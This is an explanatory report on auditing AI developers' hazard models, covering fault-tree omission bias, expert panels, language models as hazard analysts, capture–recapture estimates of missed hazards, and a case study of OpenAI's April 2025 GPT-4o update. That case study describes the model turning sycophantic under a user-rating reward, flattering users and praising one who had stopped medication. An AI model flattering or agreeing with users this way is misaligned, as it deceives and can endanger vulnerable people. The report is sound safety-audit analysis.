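The classic evidence on missing entries comes from *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 2012), a reprint of a 1978 paper. The researchers showed people a diagram of the reasons a car might not start, with seven main branches: battery, starting system, ignition system, fuel system, other engine problems, mischief or vandalism, and "all other problems". Participants imagined 100 cases of a car that would not start and estimated how many belonged to each branch. Other participants saw the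 same diagram with three branches removed.

Anyone who noticed the gap should have moved the missing cases into "all other problems". These are the averages for students:

| Branches removed | Cases put under "all other problems" | Cases that belonged there, judging by the full diagram |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| Starting system, ignition system, mischief | 14.0 | 46.8 |
| Battery, fuel system, other engine problems | 22.7 | 61.1 |

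In the second row, 39 cases out of 100 no longer had a branch, and the students moved only about six of them to "all other problems". They attributed most of the rest to the branches they could still see. Experienced mechanics did better, but they raised "all other problems" by only about half as much as they should have. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also reports that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still did not adjust fully.

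Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for why people overlook causes missing from a fault-tree diagram. People might find it hard to think of causes the diagram doesn't suggest, might be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or might trust whoever drew the diagram to have included everything important. Difficulty thinking of causes was a broad problem, and uncertainty about branches made it worse. An auditor therefore can't solve the problem just by warning experts that the developer's list may be incomplete, because they would still struggle to think of what isn't on it.

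Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people considered a branch more important when they saw it split into two. A developer that gives attacks on its system five rows and mistakes by patients one row may therefore unintentionally lead a reviewer to consider the attacks more important.

The auditor should ask experts to list causes of harm before they see the hazard model. The auditor can give them a short description of the system's tasks, users and setting, because without it they will list only generic dangers. After submitting their lists, the experts can study the developer's model and look for finer gaps, such as a wrong range or a missing interaction.

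### A panel for the prescription assistant

Suppose an auditor invites five people to examine the invented prescription assistant: a community pharmacist, a hospital doctor, a software engineer, a specialist in attacks on language models, and a patient who takes the blood thinner warfarin. Each gets a one-page description and an hour alone to write down how a refill could hurt someone.

The patient mentions buying ibuprofen at a supermarket for a sore knee. The pharmacist writes that some customers fill one prescription at this chain and another at a cheaper shop. The auditor merges the two entries into one cause, drugs obtained elsewhere. Taking ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of serious bleeding, but the assistant approves the warfarin because the ibuprofen isn't on the record.

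No design document mentions this possibility. The developer's variable "current drugs" means the drugs on the patient's record, but harm depends on the drugs the patient takes. A corrected model needs both variables, with arrows from the drugs taken to the drugs on record and to patient harm.

The earlier analyses covered similar gaps but not this one. The STPA included a hospital prescription that had not yet reached the record, but the supermarket ibuprofen will never reach it. The HAZOP team considered an assistant that reads only some of the drugs and relied on a check that compares the number read with the total on the record. That check would miss this patient's ibuprofen because the record itself is incomplete.

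The assistant also removed a safeguard that nobody had written down. A pharmacist at the counter can ask what else a patient is taking, but a patient who requests a refill from the assistant may never have that conversation.

After the discussion, the panellists privately score how much the cause matters, from 0 to 10. The pharmacist and the patient give it 9 and the other three give it 2, so the average is 4.8. A coordinator who kept only causes with an average of 5 or more would discard the panel's best discovery. The auditor should instead keep any cause for which someone can describe a believable path to harm. The other panellists can challenge that path, but they shouldn't be able to remove the cause by majority vote.

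If the developer has no record of considering drugs from elsewhere, the auditor counts them as an omission. The panel's answer is some evidence that the omission was unreasonable, because two people with no special knowledge of AI named the cause within an hour. Warnings on ibuprofen packets and pharmacists' ordinary practice would be stronger evidence. The precaution is also easy, since the assistant could ask each patient about other medicines, although some patients would forget to mention them.

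### Whom to invite

*Co‐designing and building an expert‐elicited non‐parametric Bayesian network model* calls the definition of an expert vague and suggests that a large, diverse group is the best choice. It also recommends stating clearly who runs the exercise, who leads the discussion and who supplies the judgements, especially if one person has several of these roles. For instance, an engineer who works for the developer can explain the design to the panel, but has an interest in the panel finding few omissions.

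Hospitals bring several professions together to examine how their procedures could fail. *Use of Failure Mode and Effect Analysis Methods* reviews such work in the care of children and adolescents. Of the 21 procedures it covers, 11 concerned prescribing, dispensing or giving drugs. The hospitals chose employees for the teams, such as nurses and doctors, based on their experience, profession or availability. These employees' knowledge of the ward may not extend to what patients do elsewhere, such as what they buy at the supermarket.

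Adding more people helps less if they have similar backgrounds. Suppose each software engineer has a 5 per cent chance of thinking of drugs from elsewhere, and a patient has a 50 per cent chance. If ten engineers think independently, the chance that at least one of them names this variable is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent, which is still lower than the chance that one patient does. The engineers' combined chance is probably even lower, since people who trained together and read the same papers tend to overlook the same things.

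Recruitment methods can make a panel more uniform than its organisers intend. For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) found 303 specialists through influential papers, recommendations and professional networks, and invited them to take a survey. They tried to include people from different regions and institutions. Only 76 took part, and the share from industry fell from 17 per cent of those invited to 8 per cent of those who answered. Of the respondents, 92 per cent had relevant publications. An auditor who recruited this way would find few people who use AI systems but do not work on them.

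The auditor should choose which professions and types of user to consult from the description of the system, before looking at any accident report. Otherwise the auditor could easily invite the person who will name the known cause. Hindsight bias also makes panellists who have heard about an accident poor judges of what was obvious beforehand.

### Expert panels in AI research

In Uuk and colleagues' survey, experts rated a fixed list of 27 measures for reducing four kinds of risk. The measures included independent audits, incident reports and whistleblower protection. Because the list was fixed, the ratings can show that experts like a listed measure, but not that a better one is missing.

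The researchers recognised this and added open questions in which participants could propose other measures, which makes the survey considerably better than a plain rating exercise. But participants could see the 27 measures when they answered, and the fault-tree experiment suggests they would have proposed more if they had made their own lists first.

The most detailed elicitation of numbers for AI risk comes from SaferAI, a research organisation. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of cyberattack in which AI might help the attacker. They settled the structure first, by combining types of attacker, target and method. The example categories in the companion paper on methodology give 560 possible combinations. The team narrowed the possibilities to nine scenarios and revised the list several times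 with four cybersecurity experts. They favoured attacks that had been common, and removed unrealistic ones, near-duplicates and those in which they expected AI to make little difference.

They then used IDEA to get numbers for one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small company. Nine of the 43 experts they approached agreed to take part. The model had ten factors, such as the number of attackers and the chance of breaking in. The experts estimated each factor at five levels of AI ability, which made 50 sets of estimates per person. The estimates varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers, than for probabilities. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the baseline without AI, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline.

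The researchers did not ask the experts to name a missing factor in any of the 50 estimates. The experts could still have raised one in their written reasons or in the workshop between the two rounds, so an auditor should read those records as well as the final numbers. The researchers also stated that they counted only economic harm, for simplicity, while recognising that cyberattacks can cause psychological harm and deaths. An auditor can argue about whether that exclusion was justified.

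Murray and Barrett's team point out a drawback of dividing a risk into many steps. An expert who estimates the overall chance of a break-in can allow for routes that nobody has listed, but analysts who specify each route will miss some. An auditor could use this difference to look for gaps. If an expert puts the overall chance of a break-in at 20 per cent but the listed routes account for only 12, the auditor can ask what the expert had in mind for the other eight percentage points. The expert may have been thinking of a missing route, or the estimates may just be inconsistent.

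### Language models as extra analysts

Several teams have measured how well language models find hazards. Nair, Court and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, tested them on software that plans radiotherapy for cancer patients. People had already analysed this system twice, listing 68 possible failures in one study and 290 in the other. The team used four language models to suggest more.

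The models produced 190 suggestions. The team rejected 44 of them (23 per cent) as too vague, implausible or irrelevant, and removed 67 duplicates. The other 79 were not on the earlier human lists. Most were minor, and only three exceeded an earlier study's threshold for high risk. All three concerned people: users might skip a check because they think the software has done it, they might assume that a colleague is responsible, or nobody might have the job of checking the software's outlines of organs and tumours. Hospital staff in South Africa considered these risks plausible but had local safeguards against them.

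This is good evidence that a language model can add to a list that experts have already worked on. It is weaker evidence that the model was necessary, because no comparison group spent the same time looking again without one. The counts also don't show how many of the earlier human findings the models would have missed working alone.

The models were less reliable with numbers. Their average risk score for the 79 failures was 110, compared with 36 from the experts. In SaferAI's ransomware study, simulated experts based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave probabilities within 6 per cent of the human estimates on average, but some of their quantities were up to 70 per cent lower. An auditor therefore can't correct models' estimates by always adjusting them in the same direction.

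Models working without human help have produced many more false alarms. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, gave four models a diagram of a chemical process and compared their HAZOP worksheets with one prepared by experts. All four scored above 86 per cent for similarity to the experts' worksheet, but only 19 to 37 per cent of their scenarios were valid. The cheapest model cost about one cent per worksheet, but a reviewer would have to read roughly three to five scenarios to find each valid one.

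Results for STPA are similar. *Large language models powered system safety assessment* (Kaya, Bovell, Sujan and colleagues, 2025) found weaknesses in analyses by both ChatGPT and Gemini. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) cites one study in which about half of the unsafe control actions from ChatGPT-4 needed expert correction, and another in which 64 per cent of a model's answers contained useful information. Most of these results come from models that newer ones have overtaken, so current false-alarm rates may be much lower.

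Using several models may add less variety than using several people. In *Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal*, researchers asked language models and human experts to identify the limitations of studies on microbes and cancer. The models tended to name the same limitations, while the experts named different ones that complemented each other. If four models all leave out drugs from elsewhere, an auditor should not count that as four independent omissions.

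Siddique argues that an engineer who starts from an AI system's list of hazards will spend most of the available time checking it, and will doubt any hazard the system did not mention. He estimates that checking takes 60 to 70 per cent of the effort, but he did not measure this. He proposes two safer arrangements. People and the AI system can work separately before someone merges their lists, or people can finish their own list and then ask the system what they missed.

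After an accident, a language model has one advantage over a human panel, because the auditor can choose a model whose training data ends before the accident, while people who have read about it cannot forget it. If that model sees only the design documents from before the release and names drugs from elsewhere as a possible cause, the developer could probably have found the cause at little expense. The auditor must keep the prompt neutral and save every answer, because someone who already knows the cause can easily steer a model towards it.

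## Estimating how many hazards were missed

An auditor who has used STPA, HAZOP and a panel of experts will have a longer list of hazards, but still won't know how many are missing. The auditor can estimate this using capture–recapture, which needs lists of hazards from two teams that examined the same system without seeing each other's work. The auditor then estimates the total number of hazards from how much the lists overlap.

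### From tagged animals to hazard lists

Biologists use capture–recapture to estimate the size of animal populations. Suppose they catch 20 fish in a lake, tag them and put them back. Once the fish have mixed, they catch 30 and find tags on 15. Half of the second catch has tags, so about half of all the fish in the lake should too. Since there are 20 tagged fish, the lake holds about 40.

Caseley, Guerra and Froome (2006), in *Measuring Hazard Identification*, apply the same reasoning to hazards. The first team's list takes the place of the tagged fish, and the second team's list takes the place of the second catch:

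N = N1 × N2 / N12

N is the estimated total number of hazards, N1 and N2 are the numbers that the first and second teams found, and N12 is the number that both found. Each team's list can also be used to measure the other team's detection rate. The first team's rate is N12/N2, the share of the second team's hazards that it also found, and the second team's rate is N12/N1.

In the invented pharmacy example, the developer might list 20 causes of harm and the auditor 30, with 15 in common. The estimated total is 20 × 30/15 = 40. The developer's detection rate is 15/30, or 50 per cent, and the auditor's is 15/20, or 75 per cent. Together they have listed 35 causes, so about five are missing from both lists, though the estimate doesn't identify them.

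*Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) derives the same formula in a way that makes its main assumption easier to see. Of the developer's 20 causes, the auditor found 15 and missed 5, a ratio of three to one. If the two searches were independent, the same ratio should hold for the causes the developer missed. The auditor found 15 of those, so it probably missed another 5.

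### Two contractors bidding for the same job

Caseley and his co-authors tested the method on a real project. Two companies were competing to supply the UK Ministry of Defence with equipment for a land vehicle, and each kept a log of hazards. An independent safety auditor compared the logs halfway through the assessment phase. A different auditor, who had not seen the first results, compared them again at the end.

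| | Midpoint, all hazards | Midpoint, without the dropped enhancements | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor 1's hazards | 46 | 45 | 40 |
| Contractor 2's hazards | 40 | 33 | 41 |
| On both lists | 22 | 22 | 35 |
| On at least one list | 64 | 56 | 46 |
| Estimated total | 46 × 40/22 = 83.6 | 45 × 33/22 = 67.5 | 40 × 41/35 = 46.9 |
| Estimated number missed by both | 19.6 | 11.5 | 0.9 |
| Contractor 1's detection rate | 55% | 67% | 85% |
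| Contractor 2's detection rate | 48% | 49% | 88% |

The enhancements were optional extras that the Ministry later abandoned. They account for one of Contractor 1's hazards and seven of Contractor 2's, with none in common. Leaving them out lowers the midpoint estimate by 16, to 67.5, which can be fairly compared with the estimate of 46.9 at the end.

Caseley and colleagues suggest that the detection rates rose because the contractors' work had matured. But the second auditor may also have been more willing to treat two entries as the same hazard. The number of hazards on at least one list fell from 56 to 46, so at the midpoint the contractors had already listed more hazards than the final estimate of the total. Changes to the designs may have removed some, and the contractors may have merged others. Unlike fish, hazards have no natural unit, so the total depends partly on how people divide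 them into rows.

The two teams had the same user requirements and safety standard, and both used HAZOP, checklists and experience from earlier projects. On three tasks related to finding hazards, one team spent 344 hours and the other 350. This makes the comparison fair, because neither list was short for lack of effort. But sharing a standard and techniques also makes the searches less independent, since both teams may overlook the same hazards. An auditor should therefore treat the final figure of 0.9 missed hazards as a minimum.

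The contractors often disagreed about the severity of hazards they had both found. They gave 23 of the 35 shared hazards the same rating, but differed by one level on seven, two levels on three, and three levels on two. In those last two cases, one contractor rated the hazard negligible and the other rated it catastrophic. Some differences had a good explanation, such as one design's use of more toxic materials. Capture–recapture counts all 35 hazards as successes, so it can't detect a risk that a developer listed but underrated.

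The hazards that only one contractor listed may be more useful to an auditor than the estimate. For example, only Contractor 1 listed excessive vibration, and only Contractor 2 listed inadequate ventilation. At the end of the phase, the Ministry told the winning contractor about some of its possible omissions.

### How matching changes the answer

Some of the hazards the two defence contractors listed were worded almost identically, but others were harder to match. One contractor wrote "Exposure to excessive noise" and the other "High audible noise level", which could also cover noise that reveals soldiers' position to an enemy. Contractor 1 had separate entries for a stressful working environment, inadequate training and inadequate technical manuals, while Contractor 2 had a single entry, "Human error".

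Broad entries can inflate a developer's detection rate. A generous auditor could match the catch-all row "the assistant injures a patient" to every cause on the other list, which would give the developer a rate of 100 per cent.

*Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) shows how much matching can matter. The study recruited two groups, each with three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer, to list the risks in a London service for patients who take warfarin. One group spent two hours answering "what if" questions about each step of the service and listed 61 risks. The other spent six hours on a healthcare version of FMEA and listed 72.

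Two of the researchers then compared the lists separately. Their agreement, measured by a statistic called kappa, was 0.48, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. They added a category for partial matches and counted each as half a match. One risk on one list could match two on the other, so the number of shared risks was 22.5 or 23, depending on which list they started from. They used a version of the formula by the statistician Douglas Chapman that corrects a bias in small samples:

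N = (N1 + 1) × (N2 + 1)/(N12 + 1) − 1

The average of the two counts is 22.75 shared risks, which gives a total of 62 × 73/23.75 − 1, or about 190, the figure Potts and colleagues report. The total would be about 150 if partial matches counted as full matches, and about 258 if they didn't count at all. The number of risks that both groups missed would range from 46 to 141, depending only on how the researchers treated partial matches. An auditor should therefore report a strict and a generous estimate instead of a single figure.

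### Easy hazards and shared blind spots

The formula also gives the wrong answer if some hazards are much easier to find than others. Suppose the prescription assistant has 100 hazards, of which 40 are obvious and 60 are obscure. Two teams work separately, and each finds 90 per cent of the obvious hazards and 10 per cent of the obscure ones. On average, each team lists 36 + 6 = 42 hazards, and the two lists share 40 × 0.9² + 60 × 0.1² = 33, so the estimated total is 42 × 42/33, or about 53. Since the teams have found 51 between them, the auditor would conclude that about two hazards remain, when there are actually 49.

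Those 49 hazards may include some of the worst. In *PHAs*, an article on common mistakes in process hazard analysis, Miller and Lakhani (2025) warn that many industrial teams focus on common hazards and neglect unlikely events with severe consequences.

Copying, like easy hazards, can make the estimate too low. AI developers have borrowed from each other's safety frameworks, so two companies' lists of risks may overlap heavily even if both searched badly. An auditor who put those lists into the formula would get a reassuringly low total.

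The estimate can also be too high. A security specialist and a pharmacist may each do an excellent job and find almost none of the same hazards, because they look for different things, and that small overlap would inflate the estimate. The two groups in the warfarin study used different methods for different lengths of time, which could have inflated the figure of 190.

Neither team can find a hazard outside the scope of both searches, and such hazards don't affect the overlap between their lists. Both warfarin groups worked from the same diagram, which covered only tasks under the service's direct control. Earlier investigations and interviews had identified communication with family doctors and other services as a major problem, but it was largely absent from both lists. Neither group mentioned hygiene or safe needle handling. One group discussed whether patients understood their treatment,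 but set this aside because it didn't fit the structure of the exercise. The estimate of 190 leaves out all such risks, and more teams using the same diagram would probably have missed them too.

A count gives a minor hazard the same weight as a fatal one. An auditor could make a separate estimate for severe hazards, but there may be too few to work with. The FMEA group gave the highest rating to 12 of the risks it wanted to pursue, and none of them had a full match on the other list, so the basic formula would divide by zero. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) instead concerns the chance that someone encounters an unknown fault, which accounts for how often a fault appears but not for how much damage it does.

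### Tests on documents with known defects

Nobody knows how many hazards the defence equipment had, so nobody can check the estimate. Software engineers have run better tests by asking several inspectors to look for mistakes in the same document, then comparing the resulting estimate with the known number of mistakes.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) tested this method on data from real inspections of requirements documents. The estimates tended to be too low. With fewer than four inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough, and the shortfall could be substantial. Correcting the estimates using the estimation errors from earlier inspections did not work well, so an auditor can't fix the problem by adding a standard percentage.

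Two lists can still help someone decide whether to look again. El-Emam and Laitenberger simulated pairs of inspectors under 48 combinations of inspector skill, defect difficulty and share of difficult defects. Using Chapman's formula to decide whether to reinspect a document led to better decisions than the usual practice of never reinspecting. A second inspection often has plenty left to find, since a review they cite found that inspections catch an average of only 57 per cent of defects in code and design documents.

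A third or fourth team makes it possible to allow for easy and difficult hazards. With two lists, the auditor has only one overlap to work with. With four, the auditor can count how many hazards one team found, how many two teams found, and so on. If many hazards appear on only one list, there are probably more that appear on none. Briand and colleagues recommend an estimator called the jackknife, which uses this information. In its simplest form, it is

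N = D + f1 × (k − 1)/k

where D is the number of different hazards found, f1 is the number that only one team found, and k is the number of teams.

In the example with 100 hazards, four teams would together find 60.6 on average, including 17.6 found by only one team. The jackknife estimate is 60.6 + 17.6 × 3/4, or about 74. This is much better than the two-team estimate of 53, but still well short of 100.

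Hazards that appear only once also help an auditor decide whether another search is worthwhile. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) describes the Good–Turing statistic, which estimates the chance that the next observation will be new by dividing f1, the number of items seen only once, by the total number of observations. The four teams make 4 × 42 = 168 entries, so the chance is 17.6/168, or about 10 per cent. A fifth team with similar skills would list about 42 hazards, of which about four would be new. An auditor applying the Hand formula needs an estimate of what a further search would find, and this statistic is one way to get it. It does not measure whether the four new hazards would be serious enough to justify the cost.

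### How often analysts foresee real accidents

Comparing a hazard list with later accidents is a harder test than comparing it with another list. The Finnish researcher Jouko Suokas developed measures for both comparisons in the 1980s. *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis* (Suokas, 1985) applied them to HAZOP and to a method called work safety analysis, and *Evaluation of the Quality of Safety and Risk Analysis* (Suokas, 1988) proposed them for general use. The HAZOP results in this table come from Caseley and colleagues' summary of the 1985 work.

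| Measure | What it compares | Result for HAZOP |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Hazards one team found, as a share of all those found in the experiment | 100% in only one of three studies; as low as 50% after including deviations and underlying factors |
| Coverage | Hazards the method found, as a share of those found by any method that it was meant to look for | 89% |
| Validity | Hazards in accident reports that the method had found, as a share of all hazards in those reports | 71% |

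Reliability overstates how many of the hazards a team found because it ignores those that every team missed. At the midpoint of the defence study, Contractor 1 had found 46 of the 64 known hazards, a reliability of 72 per cent (the paper prints 60.6 per cent, apparently by mistake), but its estimated detection rate was 55 per cent. Validity is closer to what an auditor wants to know, but it depends on which accidents have happened so far. Suokas also found that experience did not guarantee a better list, and in one case the most experienced analyst found the fewest hazards.

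Park, Pasman and Rogers (2018), in *Does a HAZOP reveal to us all the hazards we need to know*, report that studies done after incidents commonly find that analysts had identified only half of the important scenarios. Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, found a similar result. They collected 51 incidents from seven Finnish process plants and 18 from a data bank, and judged which contributing causes HAZOP, FMEA and two other methods would have identified. The overall figure was 55 per cent, with 66 per cent for physical causes, 49 per cent for human causes, and 33 per cent for causes in management and information.

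These percentages may be too high, because nobody had applied the methods to the plants for this test. The researchers already knew what had gone wrong when they decided what an analyst would have noticed, so hindsight may have biased their judgments.

Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) avoided this problem in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* by using analyses that hospital staff had carried out. Two teams in the same English hospital trust had each used FMEA to examine how staff prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics. According to Potts and colleagues, the teams described the process similarly but identified few of the same risks. Shebl and colleagues compared the teams' findings with 22 relevant reports from the trust's incident database, and 13 of the reports (59 per cent) were of a type that the teams had listed. Seven of the other nine involved patients who did not receive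 a dose, which was the most frequently reported problem and one that neither team had thought of.

With only 22 incidents, the true rate could plausibly be from about 40 to 77 per cent. The incidents that matched the teams' lists caused minor or no harm, so the result is little evidence of how well FMEA predicts disasters.

If careful teams often miss roughly a third to a half of what later goes wrong, an auditor can't infer carelessness from a single omission. The pharmacy developer could cite the Finnish figure of 33 per cent to argue that analysts often overlook management problems such as a pharmacist's workload. But the four methods in that study did not include STPA, which directs analysts' attention to such problems. An average is also weak evidence about any one hazard. Two hospital teams overlooked missed doses, for example, although that was not an obscure hazard.

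Research that looks only at accidents can't supply a hit rate. *Oversights and Omissions in Process Hazard Analyses* (Kaszniak, 2009) used investigations by the US Chemical Safety Board to show how such analyses go wrong. Across 21 major incidents, the most common weakness was failure to identify a credible cause. However, the data exclude any accidents that successful analyses prevented.

### A second review with "cold eyes"

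Another way to find out what a team missed is to repeat the whole analysis. In *Comparing PHA Review Techniques*, MacGregor (2012) compared HAZOPs from the oil and gas industry with a "cold eyes" review. MacGregor's later *Results Matter* expanded the work to three facilities. The second method, called Process Flow Failure Modes, has someone follow the process through the drawings and list equipment failures and operator mistakes before the team meets. The HAZOPs listed 822 causes of trouble, about half the 1,682 listed with the new method.

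Only the third facility, an oil-processing unit, had full team reviews with both methods. The HAZOP listed 688 causes, 95 of which were missing from the second review. The second review listed 1,470 causes, 1,024 of which were missing from the HAZOP. So the HAZOP found 446 of the second review's 1,470 causes (30 per cent), while the second review found 593 of the HAZOP's 688 (86 per cent). The two counts of shared causes, 446 and 593, differ probably because an entry in either review could match several in the other.

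The comparison favours the second method in several ways. MacGregor promotes it, and prepared the lists for the first two facilities without holding a full review. For the third, someone had checked the drawings against the actual equipment. The second review found more than twice as many causes but made only about a third more recommendations, so the extra causes seem to have mattered less than one would expect from their number. The HAZOP team at the first facility also raised five causes that nobody could have found from the drawings, such as ones involving maintenance or equipment location.

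At the first facility, the HAZOP team listed nearly as many distinct causes as the other method in the first part of the plant (23 against 24), but far fewer in the last part (2 against 10). MacGregor suspects that the team was tired or running out of time, which may explain some of the gap between the two methods. An auditor who repeats a developer's HAZOP could therefore start with the parts the team examined last.

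### What a study of an AI system would need

Nobody appears to have published a capture–recapture estimate for an AI system's hazard model, although such a study could easily have gone unnoticed. Researchers have applied the method to related problems. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) uses it to estimate what AI agents did from incomplete logs, but tests it only on synthetic data. It also cites a project called VSAT, which estimates how much language models miss when they audit the security of web applications.

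*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* applies similar statistics to rubric items and other text collected for language-model tasks. Matching is a problem there too, because if the software fails to recognise two paraphrases as the same item, it counts both as new and the estimate of what remains unfound is too high.

Existing comparisons of hazard lists for AI are of limited use. For example, the same person led both the STPA and the FMEA of image generators, so the two analyses were not independent. Two companies' red teams may not be comparable either. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, red-teaming results can depend heavily on who is in the team, what instructions they receive, how many rounds of attacks they make and which tools the model can use. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) says that in-house teams may lack diversity and may favour the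 developer's own categories of harm, which would lead two teams from the same company to miss similar hazards.

A developer also cannot use safety tests that found no failures as evidence that its list of hazards is complete. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a result like this should change someone's beliefs. A fairly small benchmark can provide good evidence that a common type of failure is absent, but the eight sets of tests in the study were several orders of magnitude too small to provide it for rare catastrophes. The calculation also covers only harms that the testers had already thought of.

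A useful study of an AI system would need the following:

1. **The same starting point.** Every team gets the same design documents, all from before the release, and nobody sees the developer's hazard model or another team's list.
2. **At least four teams.** They should include people from outside AI, and copies of one language model should not count as separate teams.
3. **A rule for what counts as one hazard.** For example, each entry could name one variable and the path by which it leads to harm.
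4. **Blind matching.** Two people match the entries without knowing which team wrote them, then publish how often they agreed and both a strict and a generous estimate.
5. **Records of effort and severity.** Readers can then see whether one team simply worked longer, and whether the unmatched hazards were serious.
6. **A case with a known answer.** The teams also examine a design in which the researchers have planted gaps, so that the researchers can measure how far the estimate is from the truth.

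The planted gaps would have to vary in difficulty, because a test with only obvious ones would make every team look good. The researchers could also keep the lists and compare them with incidents reported in the first year after release. This would measure validity in Suokas's sense, although it would miss unreported incidents.

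## Deciding whether an omission was unreasonable: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. ChatGPT had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI then published an account of its release checks that is detailed enough for an auditor to judge whether the gaps in them were unreasonable.

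The eight-step procedure used here combines negligence law, hazard-finding methods and research on human judgement. It is not an established standard. No court or regulator has adopted it, and nobody has tested whether two auditors following it would reach the same findings.

1. Fix the date on which the developer decided to release the system, and judge it by what people could know then.
2. Reconstruct the developer's hazard model from its documents.
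3. Ask independent teams to list the variables they would expect, without telling them what went wrong.
4. Compare the lists and sort the gaps into omissions and exclusions.
5. For each gap, find out whether the developer knew about it by that date, or could have found it by ordinary methods.
6. Weigh the cost of looking against the expected harm, as in the Hand formula.
7. Hear the developer's reply and test it.
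8. Give each gap a graded finding, and state what evidence would change it.

### How the update reached users

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, explains how the company trains these updates. The model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, engineers combined changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

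For the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that engineers made many versions of the update and narrowed them to a handful. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users. A version that staff called HH won. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. But Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, tried HH and said that it felt off.

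OpenAI launched the update anyway, starting the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finishing it on Friday. By Sunday the company could see a problem, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former technology officials from US agencies, collects users' reports from those days. In one, ChatGPT praised a user who described stopping medication and hearing radio signals through the walls. In another, it endorsed a business idea to sell excrement on a stick.

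### The date and the release checks

An auditor should judge the omission as of 24 April 2025, when the rollout began, and disregard later complaints, research and lawsuits. The auditor can use the account OpenAI published on 2 May as evidence of which checks the company had run, but shouldn't treat its later view that the launch was "the wrong call" as proof of carelessness.

Judging whether OpenAI withdrew the update quickly enough requires a separate date, Sunday 27 April. OpenAI did well on speed, since it began correcting the problem that night.

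OpenAI has not published a hazard model for the update, so the auditor has to infer one from the release checks.

| Check | What OpenAI looked at | Chance of detecting sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality, general usefulness | Low: none of them tracked it |
| Spot checks by experts | Whether the model felt helpful, respectful and true to the company's values | Fair: some testers felt that something was off |
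| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus questions on topics such as suicide and health | Low, unless a question happened to provoke it |
| Frontier-risk tests and red-teaming | Severe harms such as cyberattacks, and other risks from frontier models or risky new products | Low: OpenAI may not have run them for a routine update |
| A/B tests | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences, usage | Very low: users often like flattery |

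The last row shows a flaw in the design. OpenAI used thumbs ratings both to train the model and to test it. In an invented example, users' approval is the sum of an answer's quality and its flattery. The old version scores 70 for quality and 5 for flattery, or 75 in total. The new one scores 68 and 15, or 83. The A/B test would show an improvement even though quality had fallen. OpenAI needed a separate measurement of flattery to detect the problem.

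The checks also focused more on people who set out to do harm than on ordinary users whom an agreeable answer might hurt. Monitoring after release had a similar gap. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

### Hindsight bias

All this is easy to see now, but people who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. An auditor who arrives after an accident has this problem, as a jury does.

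Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, measured the effect in a mock negligence case. They divided 76 Stanford students among three versions of a half-hour recording with slides. The recording was about whether the city of Duluth should employ someone to watch a drawbridge in winter, in case ice and debris collected under it and caused a flood.

- **Planning hearing.** Students decided whether a flood was likely enough to justify the expense.
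- **Trial.** The city had hired nobody, a flood had damaged a bakery, and the owner had sued. Students decided whether the city should have hired someone.
- **Trial with a warning.** The judge also told students to beware of hindsight and to consider other ways that events could have turned out.

The three groups heard parallel evidence and used a threshold based on the Hand formula. According to Temple Law's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past*, 24 per cent of the students in the hearing wanted to hire someone, while 56.9 per cent of those in the two trial groups thought the city should have done so. These figures fit 6 of 25 students and 29 of 51. If the groups were otherwise alike, more than half of the findings against the city resulted from knowing about the flood. The sample was small, so the true gap could plausibly be from about 11 to 54 percentage points.

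The judge's warning made no significant difference. Earlier studies that Kamin and Rachlinski review also found that warning people, urging them to try harder or paying them for unbiased answers did not help. Asking people to imagine other outcomes reduced the bias in some experiments but did not remove it.

According to The Jury Expert, another study, by Hastie and colleagues, found that people who did not know the outcome put the probability of an accident at 34 per cent on average, while those who knew it said 59 per cent. A difference of that size can reverse a finding. Suppose a $400,000 precaution would prevent a $1 million loss. At 34 per cent the expected loss is $340,000, so the precaution isn't worth its cost. At 59 per cent it is $590,000, and a defendant who did nothing looks careless.

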